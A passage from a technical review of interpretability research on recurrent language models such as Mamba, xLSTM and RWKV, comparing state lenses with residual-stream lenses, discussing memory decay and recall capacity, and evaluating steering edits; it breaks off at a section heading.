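If $r_h$ had length 100 and $r_s$ had length 1, the plain sum would be almost the same as the residual readout. The normalised sum gives both parts equal weight.

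### A question about the Space Needle

One test prompt is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The answer is Canada, and Wang and Reid look for the intermediate concept *Seattle*, which the prompt never mentions.

Mamba-2 answers correctly. We take the state of block 28 just after it processes the last token of "Needle". Multiplying the state's 655,360 numbers by the block's state lens gives a vector of 2,560 numbers, which the unembedding converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Seattle* scores highest, and it still does when we read block 28's state at the end of the prompt. The residual J-lens also recovers *Seattle* at the last token of "Needle".

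In another question, about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, *May* becomes readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but does not enter the state lens's top 100 at any block. Mamba-2 still gives the correct month number, 5. The model may therefore have identified a concept even when the state lens cannot read it.

Reading out *Seattle* in the Space Needle example does not show that the model used the city to reach its answer. The question requires only the state of Washington, which the model could get directly from the landmark. *Seattle* might be an associated fact that the model retrieved but did not need.

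### Scoring known concepts

For a systematic comparison, Wang and Reid used the six families of prompts from the original J-lens study: multi-hop questions, multilingual tasks, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry, association and typo correction. Each family has between 55 and 107 prompts. Each prompt has one or more known intermediates, which do not appear in the prompt and are not its target answer.

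Let $r$ be the best rank that an intermediate reaches at any block. The score counts how many intermediates appear in the top $k$ and averages this over $k$ from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. Apart from small rounding effects, one intermediate contributes

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\log_{10} r}{2}\right)$$

A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores 0.5, and one ranked hundredth or lower scores 0. If every concept in a family had the same rank, a score of 0.795 would correspond to a rank between second and third, 0.460 to about twelfth, and 0.101 to about sixty-third.

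### What the states contained

In all four models, state lenses beat the residual J-lens on most families, and the plain joint readout beat it on at least five. The basic version of Mamba-3, SISO, has one input and one output per state update, and the MIMO variant has several of each.

| Model | Parameters | Blocks with a state lens | Families where state beats residual | Families where plain joint beats residual |
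|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 2.8B | 63 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7B | 63 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 1.5B | 23 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 1.5B | 23 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The counts for the state use the highest-scoring state lens in each family, which gives the state a small advantage. They also don't show whether each difference is larger than chance would produce.

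The detailed results for Mamba-2 all use the full-path version of the state lens, so they do not depend on choosing between lenses. In the last two columns, Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens, which keeps all the state's values but destroys their correspondence with the lens.

| Task family | Residual J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens | State lens | Normalised joint | Shuffled state | Residual plus shuffled state |
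|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.117 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.350 |

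The state lens scores higher than all three residual lenses in every family. Shuffling the state removes most of that score, so the score depends on how the state is organised. The result is weakest for poetry, where the state lens scores only 0.101 and still scores 0.049 when the state is shuffled.

Adding the residual stream to the state helps most on multi-hop questions, where the score rises from 0.557 to 0.679. Elsewhere the gain is at most 0.032, and on association the joint readout is slightly worse than the state alone. Without normalisation, the sum beats the state lens in only two of the six families.

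Normalised joint scores are also available for Mamba-1 and the basic Mamba-3:

| Task family | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 0.554 | 0.679 | 0.484 |
| Multilingual | 0.710 | 0.647 | 0.393 |
| Order of operations | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.518 |
| Poetry | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| Association | 0.337 | 0.231 | 0.141 |
| Typo correction | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.560 |

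Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 have nearly the same size and number of blocks, and they score similarly even though Mamba-2's state is eight times as large. A larger state does not seem to make these concepts easier to read. Mamba-3's lower scores are weak evidence about its design, because the model is smaller, its lenses cover only 23 blocks, and it was trained differently.

### Is the state really easier to read?

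The residual J-lens is a weak baseline in Mamba-2. It scored below both the logit lens and the tuned lens on multilingual tasks, order of operations and poetry, whereas on the transformer Pythia-2.8B it scored above both in all six task families. The gap between the state's 0.795 and the residual J-lens's 0.460 on order of operations therefore overstates the state's advantage. The gap is 0.129 against the tuned lens, the best residual method for that family. The state still scored higher than the best of the three residual lenses in every family, by between 0.052 on poetry and 0.403 on typo correction.

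The J-lens may do poorly on Mamba-2's residual stream because no single average Jacobian describes the model well. Wang and Reid calculated Jacobians at 200 positions in new text, each from a token's activation to the final vector at the same token. The average cosine similarity between pairs of these Jacobians was 0.033 at the first layer, 0.161 in the middle and 0.537 near the end. This is an indirect check because the fitted lens also averages effects on later tokens, but it suggests that the effect of an early-layer activation depends heavily on the surrounding text.

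Mamba-2's one very large residual coordinate is a less convincing explanation. That coordinate also dominates the fitted lens's output, but removing it there lowered scores on multi-hop, multilingual and arithmetic prompts and noticeably raised them only on poetry.

The joint readout also needs caution, because it beat the residual J-lens in four families even with a shuffled state. Some of the apparent benefit of adding the state must therefore come from something other than the concepts it contains. Perhaps a few strong directions push the same irrelevant words to the top of the residual readout, and adding almost any second vector weakens their influence.

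Another experiment gives this idea some support. Wang and Reid found the 16 output directions that the residual and state lenses most nearly share. In Mamba-2, these directions account for 55% of the squared size of the residual lens and 66% for the state lens. On multi-hop questions, a joint readout scored 0.679 with all directions, 0.233 with only these 16, and 0.643 without them. On typo correction, removing them raised the score from 0.714 to 0.782. Most of the readable concepts evidently lie outside a lens's strongest directions.

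Taking the best rank over all blocks also makes any lens look better than it would at a block chosen in advance. If a lens ranked 50,000 tokens at random and independently at each of 63 blocks, a given word would reach the top 100 in at least one block about 12% of the time. The average score would be about 0.03, roughly what the residual J-lens achieved on poetry. This favours Mamba-2 over models with fewer blocks, such as Mamba-3 and Pythia, but it doesn't favour the state lenses over the residual ones within Mamba-2, because both have 63 blocks to choose from.

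When Wang and Reid considered only the middle half of the network, Mamba-2's state lens still scored higher than its residual J-lens in all six families. On order of operations, it scored 0.589 and the J-lens 0.266. In Mamba-1 and both Mamba-3 models, the state lens scored higher in every family except typo correction. The advantage therefore does not come from a few blocks near either end.

The state also has the advantage of accumulating information over tokens. Each prompt comes with one position at which to look for the concept. If the model worked out *Seattle* several tokens earlier, the state may still hold it even if the residual stream at that position does not. Part of the state's lead may therefore come from keeping concepts longer rather than representing them more clearly. A transformer could also hold the concept in its key-value cache, which Wang and Reid did not decode. Their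 results support the claim that reading the state adds information about Mamba, but not that recurrent models represent more intermediate concepts than transformers do.

The recovery score also doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly. It includes prompts that the model gets wrong, and a concept can be readable without affecting the output. Finding *Seattle* near the top of a readout therefore doesn't show that the model can name the country to the north. On a separate set of 90 two-hop questions, Mamba-2 answered only 25 correctly.

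### Editing along lens directions

A lens also gives each word a direction in the state, which researchers can use to edit the model. Apart from a correction for the final normalisation, the direction for word $v$ is $(J_\ell^s)^\top W_U[v]$, where $J_\ell^s$ is either state lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another by exchanging the amounts of the two word directions in an activation. If the activation already contains more of the new concept than of the old one, the exchange reduces the new concept instead of increasing it.

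Wang and Reid propose an alternative that they call sign-guarded steering. With $a$ as the direction of the old concept and $b$ as that of the new one, both scaled to length one, they change an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

The absolute value ensures that the edit moves the activation towards $b$. If $x \cdot a = -2$, an edit without the absolute value would add $-2(b - a)$ and push the activation towards the old concept.

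They tested the method on two kinds of question. In the first, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit was meant to change its answer, for example from *Canada* to *Brazil*. The edit counted as a success if the new word entered the model's top five predictions. In the second, the edit changed an intermediate concept, and the model had to give the answer that followed from the new one. If the question was about a country's language, for example, replacing *Brazil* with *Mexico* should produce *Spanish*.

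| Model | New word in top five, state edited | New word in top five, state and residual edited | Correct new answer, state edited | Correct new answer, state and residual edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The state directions can affect the model's output. Random edits of the same size never succeeded in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and succeeded at most 10 times out of 728 in Mamba-3. Swapping the two concepts in the state worked far less often than sign-guarded steering, with one success out of 335 in Mamba-2. But the two methods make changes of different sizes, so part of steering's higher success rate may come from stronger edits.

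Changing an answer that depends on the concept was much harder. One of the 90 questions in each row already counted as a success without any edit, so the state edits in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 added almost no successes. On these questions, Wang and Reid edited the state at only 12 of Mamba-1's blocks, compared with 33 in the naming task. The models often answered with the new concept itself. When the edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about first names, all three models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

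In Mamba-3, all 16 edits that succeeded when applied to the state alone failed when applied to the residual stream as well. One of these edits changed *elephant* to *snake* in a question about an animal's nose. Editing only the state produced the requested answer, *tongue*, but editing both produced *snake*. The combined edit may promote the new word so strongly that it displaces the answer, although Wang and Reid did not test this explanation.

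The method also had low success on these questions in Pythia, which is not a recurrent model. It worked on 2 of 90 questions, and two already counted as successes before any edit. None of these models was good at the task to begin with. The three Mamba models answered between 20 and 27 of the original questions correctly, and they may not have learned many of the new answers.

Removing concepts gave a clearer negative result. Wang and Reid deleted up to ten of the word directions that best described Mamba-2's state at each block and token they edited. All 37 of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct. When they did the same to the residual stream, only 22 of the 37 did. These answers may not depend on the readable content of the state, or Mamba-2 may recover the same information from the residual stream and from other directions in the state.

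## What does compression into a fixed-size state keep readable, and what does it lose?

A concept that a lens can read from the recurrent state at one token may no longer be readable fifty tokens later. The state's contents interfere with one another and decay as new tokens arrive, and both effects limit what a fixed-size state can hold. But several recent studies find that much of the forgetting in Mamba and related models happens well before the state is full.

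### Decay

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by a decay factor. If $a_i$ is the factor at token $i$, an input that entered at token $j$ has this weight at token $t$:

$$w_{j \to t} = \prod_{i=j+1}^{t} a_i$$

With a constant decay factor of 0.95, an input keeps about 5% of its weight after 60 more tokens, whatever those tokens are. In Mamba and xLSTM, decay depends on the input, so the remaining weight depends on the text. A factor of 0.999 at all 60 tokens preserves 94% of the weight. If the factor drops to 0.05 at just one of them, slightly less than 5% remains, about the same as after 60 tokens at 0.95.

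A Mamba-2 head multiplies its whole state by one decay factor at each step, so it can't discard one item and keep another of the same age. In both Mamba and Mamba-2, the step size that determines how strongly a new token is written also sets the decay, so a strong write erases part of the earlier contents.

In a transformer, the key and value vectors of an earlier token stay in the cache exactly as the model first computed them. Attention may give them less weight later, but a probe that can read a fact from them can still read it ten thousand tokens later.

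*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measures how long one recurrent model retains its inputs. In six heads, an input's weight fell to 37% of its initial value within 1 to 3 tokens. In nine others, this took between 5 and 322 tokens. With a constant decay factor of 0.95 per token, it would take about 20 tokens. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) identifies channels in Mamba with persistently weak forgetting, many of them in layer 17, and concludes from ablations that long-term memory depends on these channels. A probe averaged over a whole state could miss them.

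### Interference

Tokens that haven't decayed share the same space. Suppose a memory stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and the value −1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A query for the first key returns

$$1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

because the two keys overlap. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out that overfilling such a memory degrades retrieval gradually, whereas other kinds of memory drop whole entries.

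Decay reduces interference by removing old entries, so a model has to trade one problem against the other. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) analyses this trade-off. Let $\tau$ be the number of tokens over which a weight falls to 37%, and $d$ the dimension of the vectors. About $\tau$ tokens are then present at once, and their chance overlaps with a query produce noise of roughly $\sqrt{\tau/d}$. A token is retrievable while its own weight exceeds the noise, which gives a maximum distance of about

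$$\Delta_{\max} \approx \frac{\tau}{2}\,\ln\frac{d}{\tau}$$

If $d$ is 2,000, raising $\tau$ from 20 to 200 makes memory last ten times as long, but tokens can be retrieved from only five times as far back, about 230 tokens instead of about 46.

### How many facts fit

Researchers usually measure a state's capacity with associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs and must return the right value when a key reappears. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models with states of 256 to 4,096 numbers. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Varying the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while keeping the state size fixed made little difference.

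The experiment is strong evidence that compression has an effect, because it varies state size separately from model size. There is no such evidence linking compression to the other differences between Mamba and transformers. For example, Mamba's early layers may be hard to decode because of its tied embeddings.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derive a similar rule from theory. The state must grow in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and they prove that no recurrent model with a fixed-size state of given numerical precision can escape this requirement. For a simplified Mamba layer of width $D$ with $N$ state numbers per channel, the chance of answering a single query about one of $F$ facts is approximately

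$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D = 64$, $N = 16$ and $V = 1{,}024$, the formula gives:

| Facts in the text | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 97% |
| 32 | 81% |
| 64 | 44% |
| 128 | 15% |

A large recurrent state can hold thousands of key-value pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer, with the same state size as their 340-million-parameter language models, on 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. It retrieved 3,018 pairs with plain linear attention and 3,442 with DeltaNet, a variant that corrects the value stored under a key before writing a new one. At their ratio of one pair per 36 numbers in the state, for a vocabulary of about 32,000, one block of Mamba-2 2.7B could hold about 18,000 pairs and one block of Mamba-1 2.8B about 2,300. These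 are rough extrapolations, since the experiment included neither model.

Facts compressed into a state can also be readable when the state looks like noise. Koren and colleagues projected the state of a small trained Mamba back into the vocabulary, using the model's own weights on both the key and value sides. The result closely matched the table of pairs in the text. A lens or probe that uses the wrong map could fail to recover those pairs from the same state.

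### Concepts and words that persist

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* tracks concepts through a prompt after they first become readable. In the Space Needle question, *Seattle* ranks first in the recurrent state of Mamba-2's block 28 at every token after "Needle", but it is readable in the residual stream only intermittently. At the tokens "its northern border", *Seattle* is outside the residual stream's top 100 at every block, and at the final token it returns to first place there in a later block.

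The state can therefore retain a concept that is temporarily unreadable in the residual stream, but it doesn't always do so, as with *May* in the emerald question. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common either pattern is.

For a more systematic test, they gave the models lists of 80 countries, first names, surnames and cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words read so far appeared among a lens's top five at one or more blocks. The averages over the last 20 words are:

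| Model | State lens | Residual J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 7.5 | about 0.8 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6.7 | about 0.5 |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | 5.9 | about 1.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | no recurrent state | 2.1 |

The residual-stream figures for Mamba are the highest combined count that Wang and Reid consider possible, minus the state count. Within each Mamba model, far more of the earlier words can be read from the state than from the residual stream. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the count depends on how many blocks have a lens. In Mamba-2, the count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when the number of blocks with a state lens increased from 23 to 63.

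The number of readable words hardly grows as the list gets longer. For one list, Mamba-3's state lens recovered 6 words after 20 had been read, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after 80, so the share fell from 30% to 11%. A second method, which splits the lens's output into up to 25 word directions, found nearly 19 list words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, so the state contains more than the lens's top five words show.

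The stored rank results contain only counts, so it is unclear how long any one word persists. A lens that named only the latest few words could produce the same numbers. The lists also group their words by category. After several cities, a model may predict another city, and a lens could then rank the listed cities highly even if the state retained none of those particular words. Counting highly ranked cities that weren't on the list would be a useful control. Pythia's cache still holds every word, so its low score doesn't mean that it has lost the list.

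### Rebuilding a text from the state

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan et al., 2025) tested how much of an ordinary text the state retains. A frozen Mamba processed the text, and a second Mamba was trained to reconstruct it from the final states of all the first model's blocks and the few recent inputs kept for the convolutions. For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better.

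On news text, reconstructions from the 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, compared with 22.7% and 12.3% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored only 0.5 on a 256-token text made up entirely of random numbers.

Lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason this small Mamba forgets numbers. Each of its blocks has a state of 24,576 values. Models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained to copy random tokens reproduced about one token per 30 values, and at that rate one block would hold about 800 tokens. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers because most individual numbers are rare in its training data. But the second model may also be responsible. It starts out as a language model, so it can guess a missing "the" from context but not a missing "57", which would make predictable words look better remembered.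 Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the second model's errors could account for some of the omissions.

Their evidence on recency is also contradictory. According to the text, the reconstructions omit tokens from the start of a sequence up to six times as often as tokens from the end, but according to the caption of the corresponding plot, there are more errors at later positions. The second model writes from left to right, so its own errors could accumulate towards the end even if the state preserves recent tokens better.

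What stays readable may also depend on what the next prediction needs. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses linear probes on models that read nested brackets. In the ordinary sequence models, the probes mostly recovered only the innermost open bracket, which is the only one that matters for the next closing bracket, or failed to recover brackets that had been open for longer. A model with a different recurrent design kept all five levels of nesting readable.

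### Where a key and its value meet

A probe for an association also has to be applied at the right token. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the correct continuation is 3. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for the position at which small two-layer models connect C with 3. They replaced the first C with another token, which made the models fail, and then, before the second layer, restored the original activations at one position. If the right answer returned, that position carried the missing information.

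In transformers, restoring the value token (the 3) recovered nearly all of the lost probability, so the model had already linked the pair there. In Mamba, H3 and Hyena, which are all alternatives to attention, restoring the final query had the largest effect. Arora and colleagues conclude that these models form the association only at the last state.

Mamba failed to learn this task when Arora and colleagues removed its short convolution. The convolution normally covers four tokens, so its input at F includes C, 3 and F, and the model could link C to 3 there. Their test covered only the value, the queried key and the end of the sequence, so it could miss an association stored at F.

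The experiment also replaced only the inputs and outputs of blocks and their components, not the recurrent state. An association can be in the state well before it appears in the residual stream. In the simplified Mamba that Koren and colleagues analysed, the convolution puts each key next to its value, and the layer adds the pair to the state as soon as the value arrives. The match appears in the residual stream only when the key occurs again.

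Probing the residual stream at the value token is therefore reasonable for a transformer, but in Mamba it could miss a link the model has made between key and value. For Mamba, we should also probe the next key, the final query and the state after each pair. The choice of layer matters too, since *Anchor* (2026) finds that long-context retrieval depends on a small set of layers whose recurrent states hold closely related information.

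The convolution also complicates comparisons of memory, because poor recall can come from a missing component outside the recurrent state. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, removed the convolution from a small Mamba-2 without changing the size of the state. Recall accuracy on 32 pairs fell from 59% to 15%, and adjusting the learning rate raised it to only 17%.

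### Lost from the state, or never stored?

Large recurrent models can lose information from the prompt even when there is little to store. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on facts stated in the prompt. When 500 unrelated tokens separated the fact from the question, recurrent models with linear updates answered 72% to 98% of questions correctly, while transformers answered at least 99.5% correctly. With 2,000 tokens in between, the recurrent models reached at most 73%, although all of them had trained on texts at least that long.

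When a recurrent model fails to recall a fact, it may never have stored the fact, may have lost it later, or may still hold it but fail to read it out. A probe on the state could separate the last case from the other two.

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) used such probes on two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gives a person's name and then a phonebook, and the model has to return that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to keep only ten digits, so capacity should not be a problem. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

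For the probes, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and read the state after the target entry. The right profession was easier to read, and from earlier layers, when the prompt marked the target, which suggests a problem with storing the information. This evidence is not conclusive, because each probe had about 21 million weights and only 12,000 training prompts, so a low score could also mean that the probe needed more data.

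Their interventions on the gates are more convincing. They copied the gate values for the target's ten digits from the run with the marker into the run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates at those ten tokens by a suitable constant made retrieval nearly perfect. These edits increase how strongly the digits enter the state but don't repair the later readout, which evidently works once the digits are there.

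The gates fail because the relevant information reaches them too late. A gate depends only on the current token's vector at its own layer. With the marker, a linear probe could distinguish the target from other entries after one or two layers; without it, the probe needed nearly ten. The gates reflected the difference only several layers later, after some of the layers that matter most for storage had already updated their states. A transformer can avoid this by returning to the cached entry when the question comes. So the failure comes from having to choose what to store, even though the state has enough room.

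Training also affects what a model stores. Boesch and Wee found that small models that could recall 32 pairs fell to chance on four pairs when distracting tokens followed them. Gradually increasing the distance between the pairs and the question during training raised accuracy from 2% to 100% with the same architecture and state size. Seven of ten runs succeeded with this method, compared with one of ten without it.

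Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar gap in a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet language model. They gave it a passage twice in a row and measured how accurately it predicted each token of the second copy. With 4,096-token passages, it was about 50% accurate, almost the same as without the first copy. After training on copying, it reached 99.8% with the same state size, but its accuracy on ordinary text with no earlier copy fell from 49% to 22%. This training can change both how the model writes to its state and how it reads from it, so the improvement doesn't show which had failed.

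In ordinary text, only about 1.7% of tokens complete a rare word pair that appeared earlier in the same context, so standard training gives little reward for recall. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. This closed the gap between four recurrent models and a transformer trained the standard way on rare word pairs from at least 512 tokens back, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

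Readout failures may still occur in other settings. Yarden and colleagues report probe accuracy over all their prompts, not separately for those the model answered wrongly. If a probe could recover the right answer from the state on those prompts, the model would have kept the information but failed to use it.

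## Do the findings extend to xLSTM, newer RWKV versions and hybrid models?

There is little evidence on recurrent language models other than Mamba. Paulo and colleagues tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on RWKV-4. There appear to be no lens studies of RWKV-5, RWKV-6, RWKV-7 or xLSTM, and no linear-probe studies of these models or RWKV-4. *Refit the Probe* includes the older LSTM and GRU networks but neither RWKV nor xLSTM. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Hybrid models, which mix recurrent and attention layers, have been studied more, mostly in 2026.

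| Model | Lenses on the residual stream | Linear probes | Work on the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | logit lens, tuned lens | none known | none known |
| RWKV-5 | none known | none known | steering |
| RWKV-6 | none known | none known | none known |
| RWKV-7 | none known | none known | learned dictionary of state writes |
| xLSTM | none known | none known | none known |
| Hybrids | logit lens | falsehoods, correctness of code | state lens, one probe, edits |

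For xLSTM and RWKV-7, we can at least check whether their designs meet the conditions that the methods require.

### The residual stream of xLSTM 7B

The 7-billion-parameter model that Beck and colleagues released in 2025 has 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each block updates the residual stream twice:

$$z = x + \mathrm{mLSTM}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = z + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(z))$$

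The mLSTM is the component with the matrix memory. Normalisation applies only to the input of each component, so the final vector is the token's embedding plus 64 component outputs. Belrose and colleagues say both lenses were mainly designed for this kind of architecture. Applying a lens to $z$, halfway through a block, could also separate what the memory adds to a prediction from what the MLP adds. A Mamba block has no such halfway point because it combines the two functions.

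xLSTM 7B has separate input and output embeddings as well as MLPs, so it lacks both of the features that might make Mamba's early layers hard to decode. RWKV-4 has the same combination. We would therefore expect the early layers of xLSTM 7B to decode about as well as RWKV-4's, although nobody appears to have checked.

A lens on xLSTM 7B also needs to apply the function $30\tanh(z/30)$, which the model uses to limit its logits to between −30 and 30 before the softmax. This function keeps the words in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together. If two words have raw logits of 30 and 20, the odds between them fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 210 to 1. Without this step, even a lens at the last layer would give the wrong probabilities and perplexity, though its top words would match the model's.

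Very large coordinates in the residual stream could also cause problems, as they do for the logit lens on some transformers. Beck and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the loss when they trained the earlier xLSTM design at this scale, and attributed them to such outliers. Training became stable after they changed the normalisation and the gates to address this, but they do not report how large the outliers are in the finished model.

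Fitting a lens to xLSTM would take little new code. Hugging Face's *xLSTM* documentation describes an option that returns the residual stream after every block. However, the model returns the recurrent state only for the last token, so following that state through a text would mean processing the text in steps.

### A lens on xLSTM's matrix memory

Nobody appears to have built a state lens for xLSTM, so we can only infer from the equations what one would have to handle. The first difficulty is the size of the state. Each block has eight heads, each with a memory of 256 × 512 numbers, which makes 1,048,576 numbers per block. That is 256 times the length of the residual-stream vector, the same ratio as in Mamba-2 2.7B. A Jacobian lens for one block would have about 4.3 billion entries, so the lenses for two blocks would have more entries than the model has parameters.

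The stored numbers also change scale from token to token. The block computes two gate values from each token, $\tilde f_t$ for forgetting and $\tilde i_t$ for input, and uses them in exponential functions. To prevent overflow, it keeps a running maximum $m_t$ and divides the memory by $e^{m_t}$:

$$S_t = \sigma(\tilde f_t)\,e^{m_{t-1}-m_t}\,S_{t-1} + e^{\tilde i_t - m_t}\,k_t v_t^\top$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying both sides by $e^{m_t}$ removes the bookkeeping:

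$$e^{m_t}S_t = \sigma(\tilde f_t)\,\big(e^{m_{t-1}}S_{t-1}\big) + e^{\tilde i_t}\,k_t v_t^\top$$

Suppose $m$ is 0 and a token arrives with $\tilde i_t = 3$, while the forget gate stays at almost 1. Then $m$ rises to 3, and the stored values for earlier tokens shrink to 5% of their previous size, although the model has forgotten almost nothing. A probe trained on the raw values could misclassify this as forgetting. Multiplying the memory by $e^{m_t}$ before applying the probe would solve the problem.

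The normaliser may matter less than it seems to. The block divides each head's readout by a single number, computed from the normaliser and the query, and then normalises the result. Dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its normalised form, so the division has little effect. The exception is a very small readout, with values below about 0.001, where a constant that prevents division by zero dominates. Beck and colleagues began training with an input-gate bias of −10, which makes each write about 0.00005 times as strong as a bias of zero would, so small readouts could be common, at least early in training.

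The second normalisation also complicates the average derivative that a Jacobian lens uses. A change of fixed size alters the normalised form of a small vector more than that of a large one, so tokens with small readouts could dominate the average even if little of interest happens at those tokens.

xLSTM 7B has no short convolution, unlike Mamba, and this affects where to look for associations. Its first block computes the key and the value from the same token's embedding, so that block's memory cannot link a name to the number that follows it. Later blocks can, because the residual stream they receive already includes information from earlier tokens. A probe for such links should therefore start at the second block.

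Despite its name, xLSTM 7B forgets more like Mamba than like the original LSTM. Its forget gate is always positive, so it shares the limit that makes parity hard for Mamba. The LSTM results in *Refit the Probe* are therefore a poor guide to xLSTM 7B.

xLSTM could also provide a cleaner test of state compression than the Mamba family does. Beck and colleagues trained versions of the 7B model with 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads, which changed the total size of the state by a factor of eight. Validation perplexity stayed between 9.52 and 9.58. Probes on these versions could show whether a smaller state holds fewer readable facts when the model predicts ordinary text equally well.

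### RWKV-7

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, introduced a version of RWKV that can erase particular entries from its state. The residual lenses should be as easy to apply as they were to RWKV-4, provided that the new version keeps the same residual design. The state is more complicated. *DREAMSTATE* (2026), a paper on generating RWKV states with a diffusion model, gives the update as

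$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t^\top (a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)\big) + v_t^\top \tilde k_t$$

The vectors are row vectors, so each column of the state corresponds to one key coordinate and each row to one value coordinate. The decay $w_t$ depends on the token, unlike the fixed decay in RWKV-5. The vector $\hat\kappa_t$ specifies a key whose contents the model removes, and $a_t$ sets how much it removes.

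Suppose keys have two coordinates, there is no decay, and removal is full. Then $\hat\kappa_t = (1, 0)$ deletes everything stored under the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A Mamba-2 head can't erase selectively like this. With $\hat\kappa_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, an entry stored under the key (1, 0) moves to (0.64, −0.48), so old entries can change position as well as shrink.

Unrolling the update shows that these changes affect only the key side:

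$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i^\top\, \tilde k_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_j) - \hat\kappa_j^\top (a_j \odot \hat\kappa_j)\big)$$

In RWKV-7, each value $v_i$ keeps its direction as long as any of it remains in the state, which suggests that a lens should decode the value side of the state. A probe that reads a fact from fixed entries of the state matrix could fail after later tokens have changed the fact's key, even if the state still contains the fact.

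In the nearest published experiment, *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on recurrent states. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Young gave the patterns the same shape as the updates that each model writes into its state, then tested the effect of replacing one of the model's writes with a learned pattern. Replacing the write kept the final prediction closer to the original than deleting it did in 92.4% of cases in a small hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and in 88.1% in Mamba-2 370M.

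On RWKV-7 1.5B, the figure was only 45.3%, while a simpler method reached 47.8%. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that learned patterns beat deletion on RWKV-7. The result is weak evidence that RWKV-7 is especially hard to read, because it covers a single head and the method also fell to 48% on a larger Qwen3.5 model.

RWKV states contain information that a trained model can use. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) stores them as representations of texts and reuses them to rank search results. But its training shapes the states for this purpose, so we can't infer from the paper what a linear probe could read from an ordinary RWKV-7.

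### Two memories in one model

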